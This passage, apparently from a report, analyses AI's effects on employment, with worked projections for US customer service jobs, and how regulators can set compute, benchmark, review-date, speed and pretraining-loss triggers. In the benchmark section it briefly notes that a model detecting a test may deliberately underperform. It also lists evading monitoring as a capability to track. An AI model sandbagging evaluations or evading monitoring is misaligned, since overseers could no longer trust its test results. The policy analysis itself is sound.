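In Arnon's projection, two values reflect the pace of AI. The labour saving on affected tasks rises from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and the affected share of the economy rises from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades. If labour receives about 60% of the income from these tasks, the gain after full adoption is 1.4% with today's values and 3.6% with the later ones. With faster progress, the later values would arrive sooner, but employers would still have to adopt the technology. AI's contribution to annual growth in this model peaks at only 0.2 percentage points, in 2032.

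#### Growth driven by computing power

The pace matters far more in *GATE*. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. One setting, the "FLOP gap", largely determines whether automation happens abruptly or over decades. According to Epoch AI, the 12% growth rate in the table already accounts for investors' uncertainty and workers' difficulty in changing jobs.

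With its standard settings, the model projected that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, compared with around 3% a year recently. The economics podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out this figure for criticism. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the model's predictions are unrealistic, partly because the model assumes that software alone can replace people in every task, when many tasks would also need robots.

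*GATE* is of little use for an employment plan because it models only two extreme cases, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good. A planner would do better to start from the official projection for an occupation, which includes ageing and other changes in demand, and add an explicit estimate of AI's effect.

### Employment so far

Employment data give some evidence that AI already affects hiring, but mostly in small groups of jobs. Arnon found that US employment in jobs that AI could do entirely, only about 1% of all jobs, was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021. Employment in jobs where AI could do 90% to 99% of the tasks was still growing, but much more slowly than before 2022. Since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, something other than AI probably caused part of that slowdown.

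The best-known evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline.

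Critics reply that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies, which employ many people in jobs exposed to AI, had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same company removes part of this problem. But a company that wants to save money may stop hiring junior programmers before it makes other cuts, with or without AI.

In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the finding of a 13% fall in employment among young people in highly exposed jobs. If they were 2% of the workforce, that fall would lower total employment by less than 0.3%. Margondai and colleagues likewise conclude that the shift in people's work towards checking and supervising AI is barely visible in labour-market data.

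Call centres are a natural place to look for AI's effect on jobs, because chatbots can do much of the work. But companies also move this work between countries, and the industry has kept growing in the Philippines. If companies move work to cheaper countries while introducing AI, job losses in the countries they leave overstate the effect of AI, and job growth in the countries they move to hides it.

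The US figures for customer service representatives, many of whom work in call centres, raise the same difficulty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* page put their number at 2,814,000 in 2024 and projected a loss of 153,700 jobs by 2034. The bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* puts it at 2,666,000 in 2025. That is 148,000 fewer in one year, almost the entire loss projected for the decade. A single year's change can reflect sampling or revisions to the data, and the counts don't show how much AI contributed. But the new projection starts from the lower number and again predicts a fall of about 5% over ten years, so a planner should not treat that rate as well established.

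### Customer service jobs at three rates of progress

An example using the same occupation shows how the five estimates combine. The duties are real, but their shares of the working day, AI's success rates in 2025 and the success rates employers require are invented. The current pace is the 0.36 a year calculated from the MIT study. The slow pace is half of that, and the faster pace is double, about the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic. Dividing the distance in log-odds between the 2025 success rate and the required one by the pace gives the number of years from 2025 to the date of ability.

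| Tasks | Share of hours | Success in 2025 | Success required | Slow | Current | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions and record-keeping | 40% | 80% | 90% | 2030 | 2027 | 2026 |
| Orders, billing and account changes | 35% | 70% | 95% | 2037 | 2031 | 2028 |
| Complaints and unusual cases | 25% | 60% | 99% | 2048 | 2037 | 2031 |

The next step is to account for the adoption lag. Arnon finds that 40% to 50% of workers typically use a major new technology ten years after its introduction. In the example, once AI can do a group of tasks, employers therefore hand over 5% of those hours each year, reaching half after ten years. This assumed rate may be too fast, because a worker who uses AI has not handed over the whole task. It may also be too slow, because 26% of US workers used generative AI at work within about two years of ChatGPT's launch.

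Finally, suppose that customers' need for service would grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, and that AI is cheap enough for all these tasks. At the current pace, AI will have been able to do the first group of tasks for 7.7 years by 2035 and the second for 4.2 years:

hours moved to AI = 40% × 39% + 35% × 21% ≈ 23%

jobs in 2035 = 2.67 million × 1.10 × 0.77 ≈ 2.26 million

That is 15% fewer jobs than in 2025. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

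| Assumption changed | Milder case | Jobs in 2035 | Stronger case | Jobs in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Half | 2.61 million | Double | 1.90 million |
| Time until half the hours move to AI | 20 years | 2.60 million | 5 years | 1.60 million |
| Success required, all tasks | 99% | 2.87 million | 90% | 1.97 million |
| Growth in demand | 20% | 2.47 million | 5% | 2.16 million |
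| Share of tasks worth automating | 23% | 2.78 million | 100% | 2.26 million |

The adoption lag affects the result most, changing it by a million jobs, compared with about 700,000 for the pace, because faster progress only brings forward the date when employers can start, while a shorter lag speeds up everything they do afterwards. The difference is even clearer over a short period, as doubling the pace would lower employment in 2028 by only about 2%.

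The success rate that employers require also matters more than the pace, and planners can often learn it by asking them. If employers accept 90% success on every task, perhaps because customers can easily reach a person when AI fails, the effect is almost as large as doubling the pace. If they insist on 99%, the number of jobs grows.

The ranking depends on how far one varies each assumption, and a planner who knows an employer's adoption schedule would find the pace more important. The assumptions can also change together. With faster progress and a five-year lag, only 0.86 million jobs would remain in 2035, a fall of 68%. This combination is plausible because more capable systems give employers a stronger reason to adopt them quickly. A planner who tested one assumption at a time would miss it.

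The official projection of 2.52 million jobs is close to the results for slow progress and for a 20-year lag. Rapid progress in AI therefore doesn't by itself prove the projection wrong. But anyone who relies on it should be able to explain why adoption will be slow.

The example leaves out the use of AI before it is reliable enough to work alone. Employers already use it with people checking the results, which saves some hours earlier than the table suggests. The method for discounting a benchmark gain gives an estimate of that saving. A full plan would also give a range of dates for each ability instead of a single date.

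### Signs that a plan needs revision

An annual review is too slow for some of these assumptions, so it helps to decide in advance which observations would change the plan. For the customer service example, they could be:

- AI's success on a fixed sample of billing tasks rises from 70% to 80% within a year. The current pace would take it only to about 77%.
- Employers hand over clearly more than 5% of the hours in a group of tasks in a year.
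- The cost of a case that AI handles, including supervision and mistakes, falls below the cost of a person in a group of tasks where it used to be higher.
- Large employers start to accept a lower success rate, or a law gives customers the right to speak to a person.
- The number of customer contacts grows much faster or more slowly than planned, or employers move a large share of the work abroad.
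- Employers stop replacing people who leave.

Hiring is likely to change before layoffs do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 341,700 openings a year for customer service representatives between 2024 and 2034, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. That is 12% of the jobs in the occupation. If employers left half of these openings unfilled, the occupation would shrink by about 6% a year without any layoffs, and people looking for their first job would notice first.

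## Writing rules that keep up with the pace

Legislators usually need years to write a law, and within months AI can gain a capability that the law names. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the law was published in July 2024 and, after amendments in 2026, will take full effect in 2028. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, AI's time horizon grows about 47-fold in the 39 months between proposal and publication. The Commission's draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states were still working on the text when ChatGPT came out, and they added such a chapter.

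Legislators can shorten the delay by writing a trigger into the rule. A trigger is a condition that brings duties into force or requires a review without a new law. The common triggers go out of date in different ways.

| Trigger | Example | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | Better algorithms let dangerous models stay below the line, while larger training runs push ordinary models above it |
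| Benchmark score | A model beats experts on a virology test | The test saturates or stops reflecting the danger |
| Speed of progress | Twice the earlier rate | The result depends on the baseline, and the scale may have unequal steps |
| Review date | Every January | More happens between reviews as AI speeds up |

### Training compute in three laws

Legislators like to use compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, reduce any risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model trained with less compute, for example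 because of its test results or number of users.

Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. The act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, and either body can extend that period by another three. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

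California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers have to publish a report on each such model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend any updates to these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

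#### Anthropic's models and the 10²⁶ line

Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so it matches California's way of counting. Vladimir_Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed that threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law, but the duties that apply to individual models would not cover its smaller ones.

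McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If so, some of this year's Claude models fall between the two thresholds and are covered by the EU's presumption but not by California's definition.

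The lower number will age too. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g each year, the threshold that catches the same capability after t years is:

threshold = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

With g = 3, the threshold has to fall to 10²⁵ after 2.1 years. With g = 6, it takes only 1.3 years.

Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. As chips get cheaper, companies far behind the frontier will train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and some of those models will be no more dangerous than models that worried nobody in 2026. To deal with this, the EU lets developers contest the classification, and California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Compute therefore works better as a simple first filter for who must test and report than as a measure of danger. backslashN points out that the problem is worse for international agreements that rely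 on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

### Benchmark scores

A test score can be a more direct measure of danger than compute is, but it can still mislead. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the safety thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and looked for measurements that could make them comparable. They found no suitable test for biological weapons. Models had already saturated one set of written questions about such threats. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models scored about 52% and experts about 22%. A rule that applied once models beat experts would already have been triggered, although evidence that AI helps people carry out a whole attack was still weak.

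Anthropic also ran trials that compared people's written laboratory plans with and without AI. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the twofold improvement that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning signal. Its reviewers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no reported margins of error, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, yet a rule with a threshold of 2 would put the two results on opposite sides. A model that detects it is being tested may also deliberately underperform.

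A trigger based on a first success needs less precision. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold of completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network at least once. Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, so both exceed it.

They would also consider who can use the model. Their formula multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. With their illustrative numbers, a model like Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone can buy access, and $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, so release decisions shouldn't rest on the dollar figures. But the comparison shows why a capability threshold could require restricted access instead of a ban.

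A rule that relies on a test needs a procedure for replacing that test. The regulator can run the old and new tests on the same models and find the equivalent score. If models that get 60% on the old test get 15% on the new one, a limit of 60% becomes 15%. The rule should also state what happens when no valid test exists, a real possibility given that Kinniment and colleagues find that capabilities are getting harder to measure. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

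### Review dates

A rule can set a review date without measuring AI, but a lot can change before the next review. The table shows how much the time horizon grows between reviews at METR's three published doubling times.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
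| 4 years | 116 times | 2,300 times | 10,300 times |

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year but to evaluate the whole law only every four years. California's review is yearly, but its recommendations take time to become law. If the Department of Technology recommends a lower threshold in January 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, because most new California laws start on the first of January after they pass.

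Governments can also postpone a date for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU gave companies 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, to meet the duties for stand-alone systems in eight high-risk categories, including recruitment and education. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026 as planned.

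Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU bought time instead of fixing them. After a postponement, the same duties will apply to systems that are more than a year more advanced. A review that must reconsider the content of the duties as well as the date would avoid this.

### Thresholds on the speed of progress

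A rule can also set a threshold for how fast capabilities improve. This helps address the danger that AI will speed up its own development, because safeguards that kept up at the old pace might not keep up at a faster one. Three companies have such thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum.

| Threshold | Required speed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI | Two years' normal progress in one year |
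| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times the 2024 rate | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" above historical rates | Not stated |
| Proposed common minimum, July 2026 | Five times a fixed earlier trend | At least three months |

Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. If compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a company that achieves that in one year has doubled its rate.

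What counts as a doubling depends heavily on the baseline. Doubling Epoch AI's 6 points a year for non-reasoning models gives 12, a rate that reasoning models exceeded before AI agents could do much research. Doubling the 14 points a year for reasoning models gives 28. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets the baseline at the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

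#### Measuring a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues turn their common threshold into a calculation with three steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability. They prefer the Epoch Capabilities Index because new tests can join it as old ones saturate.
2. Fit a trend to a fixed period in the past, such as 2024. Its slope is the baseline, r₀.
3. Compare the company's newest record-setting model with an earlier one that it released at least three months before.

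In symbols, where C is a model's score and t is its release date:

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

A company crosses the threshold if r / r₀ is at least 5. For Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers read a score of 161 off Anthropic's own version of the index. Opus 4.6 was only two months older, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and was 134 days older:

r = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

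r₀ ≈ 16.4 points a year, so r / r₀ ≈ 2.7

The baseline rate comes from two earlier Claude models, from 2024 and early 2025. Mythos's rate was 2.7 times the baseline, well short of the threshold.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy. The researchers argue that it matches Anthropic's doubling, because five times the normal speed for three months gives 4 × 3 = 12 extra months of progress, and double speed for a year gives 1 × 12. But companies would not reach the two thresholds under the same conditions. A company that runs at two and a half times its old speed for years crosses Anthropic's threshold and never reaches the common one. To reach the common threshold, a company would have to gain about 20 points on Anthropic's index in three months, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, at roughly twice its old speed. The common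 threshold is easy for companies to accept because they would reach it so late.

A lower factor requires a longer measurement period. If each score has a typical error of 2 points, the gap between two scores has an error of about 2.8 points. Measured over three months, that gives an error of 11 points a year, or 0.7 times the baseline, so a speed of 1.4 times the baseline could appear to be 2.1 times by chance. Measured over a year, the error is less than 0.2 times the baseline.

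Companies could avoid the threshold by delaying releases. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to date models by when they become available inside the company, but outsiders often can't know that date without an audit. The calculation is also backward-looking, since a new model can speed up research only after it exists.

The calculation leaves out the other condition in Anthropic's policy, that AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. That condition prevents a company from triggering the rule merely by buying more chips. But it depends on evidence that the company controls, and Anthropic had most of the best evidence removed from METR's assessment. In its proposal on measuring pace, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations continuing access to its internal data. Anterola and colleagues suggest that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever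 its cause, because defences against misuse would have less time to adapt. A regulator could combine these ideas by requiring an investigation when progress speeds up, and stricter measures if the investigation suggests that AI is the cause.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A rule that compares progress with the recent past can miss even a very large acceleration. Suppose the speed of progress rises by 30% every half-year. The table compares each half-year's speed with a fixed baseline (the speed at the start) and a rolling baseline (the average speed over the previous two half-years).

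| Months since the start | Speed, against the fixed baseline | Against the rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 6 | 1.30 | – |
| 12 | 1.69 | 1.47 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 1.47 |
| 24 | 2.86 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 4.83 | 1.47 |
| 60 | 13.79 | 1.47 |

With the fixed baseline, a rule set at double speed fires within 18 months. With the rolling one it never fires, although progress after five years is almost 14 times as fast as at the start. If speed grows by a factor g every half-year, the rolling comparison always gives:

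g² / ((1 + g) / 2)

This reaches 2 only if g is at least 1.62, so speed would have to rise by 62% every half-year, or 2.6-fold every year, before the rule detected any change. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period for this reason.

With a fixed baseline, the rule gives no further warning once speed has doubled, so it needs more thresholds, for example at four and eight times the baseline. Epoch AI also keeps refitting its index, so a regulator should recalculate the baseline from the same edition as the new scores, using the same period and models as before. A fixed baseline also depends more than a rolling one on the index having equal steps.

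### A shared limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a rule that would restrict development itself. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said agreeing to such limits would be wise.

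Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, which could be five or 19 months away. A limit on loss works in either case, so nobody has to forecast the date. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz points out that it also handles efficiency gains better than a compute limit. A more efficient training run can reach the loss limit while staying below a compute limit.

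凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan values loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it can stop a weaker model before a stronger one. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3, so a tightening limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

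Developers can also easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing one a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might change its training data or method in ways that are harder to classify as cheating.

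Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This is a serious argument against limiting loss alone, but a weaker one against a limit that also uses other measurements, as Pachocki proposed.

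#### Different tokens and unused progress

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have the same total loss of 1,170 on a passage. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, they report losses of 0.90 and 0.69. The second company would appear to be in Pachocki's danger window and the first far outside it. Dividing total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens removes the difference, as long as both companies use the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could easily assemble a shared sample.

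A harder problem is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. Suppose that during a year-long limit they find improvements that would have lowered the loss by 0.05. The next training run after the limit is lifted could use all of them at once. Someone might also leak or steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every plan for slowing AI creates a backlog like this, and they would also limit research on pretraining algorithms.

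They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, and a first agreement could be improved later. They also want a neutral body to judge compliance, but Pachocki did not name one. Besides loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking these would cover what loss misses better than any correction to loss could, but each is harder to measure.

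### Acting before a capability arrives

The case against writing rules from forecasts is that capabilities may arrive late or in a form nobody expected. The draft AI Act sorted systems by their uses, and then general-purpose models arrived that had almost any use. Forecasts of test scores have also been both too high and too low. Duties that come too early cost money, which small companies find hardest to afford, and can commit everyone to a test or safeguard that turns out to be wrong.

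The usual reply is that a conditional rule costs little until its trigger fires. An invented example shows when that is true. Suppose a set of safety duties costs companies $10 million a year, and a dangerous capability does $50 million of harm a year without them. There is a 30% chance that it arrives now and a 70% chance that it arrives in three years. Imposing the duties now wastes $30 million if the capability comes late:

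expected waste = 0.7 × $30 million = $21 million

A conditional rule needs only monitoring until then. At $0.5 million a year, that has an expected cost of about $1 million. But the duties start late, by however long it takes to detect the capability and bring them into force:

expected cost = $1 million + $50 million × delay in years

The conditional rule costs about $9 million if the delay is two months, which is about as long as METR took to publish GPT-6 Astra's time horizon. That is less than half the cost of acting now. A six-month delay raises the cost to $26 million, which is more than acting now, and the two options cost the same at a little under five months. The reply therefore holds only if officials have written the duties in advance, know who will do the testing and can act quickly on the result.

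Where the harm could be sudden and irreversible, even a two-month delay is too long, and the trigger has to fire before the capability arrives. The necessary margin is:

margin = speed of progress × (time to detect + time to respond)

If experts place the danger at 210 points on an index, and detection and response together take 11 months, the trigger should be set at about 197 points when the index rises by 14 points a year, and at about 184 when it rises by 28. Doubling the speed doubles the margin a capability rule needs, which is a good reason to lower the capability limits automatically when a speed trigger is reached.

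Conditional rules also come under pressure to change when they are about to take effect. Companies can rewrite their own policies without asking anyone. Anthropic's earlier policy had put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks, and version 3.0 dropped the category without setting one. Anthropic also expects to revise its wording on biological weapons, because many models already meet the current wording if it is read literally. A company may revise a threshold because it was badly drafted or because the company wants to escape it. Outsiders can tell the difference more easily if the company has to publish the old wording, the new wording and the latest test results together before the change takes effect.
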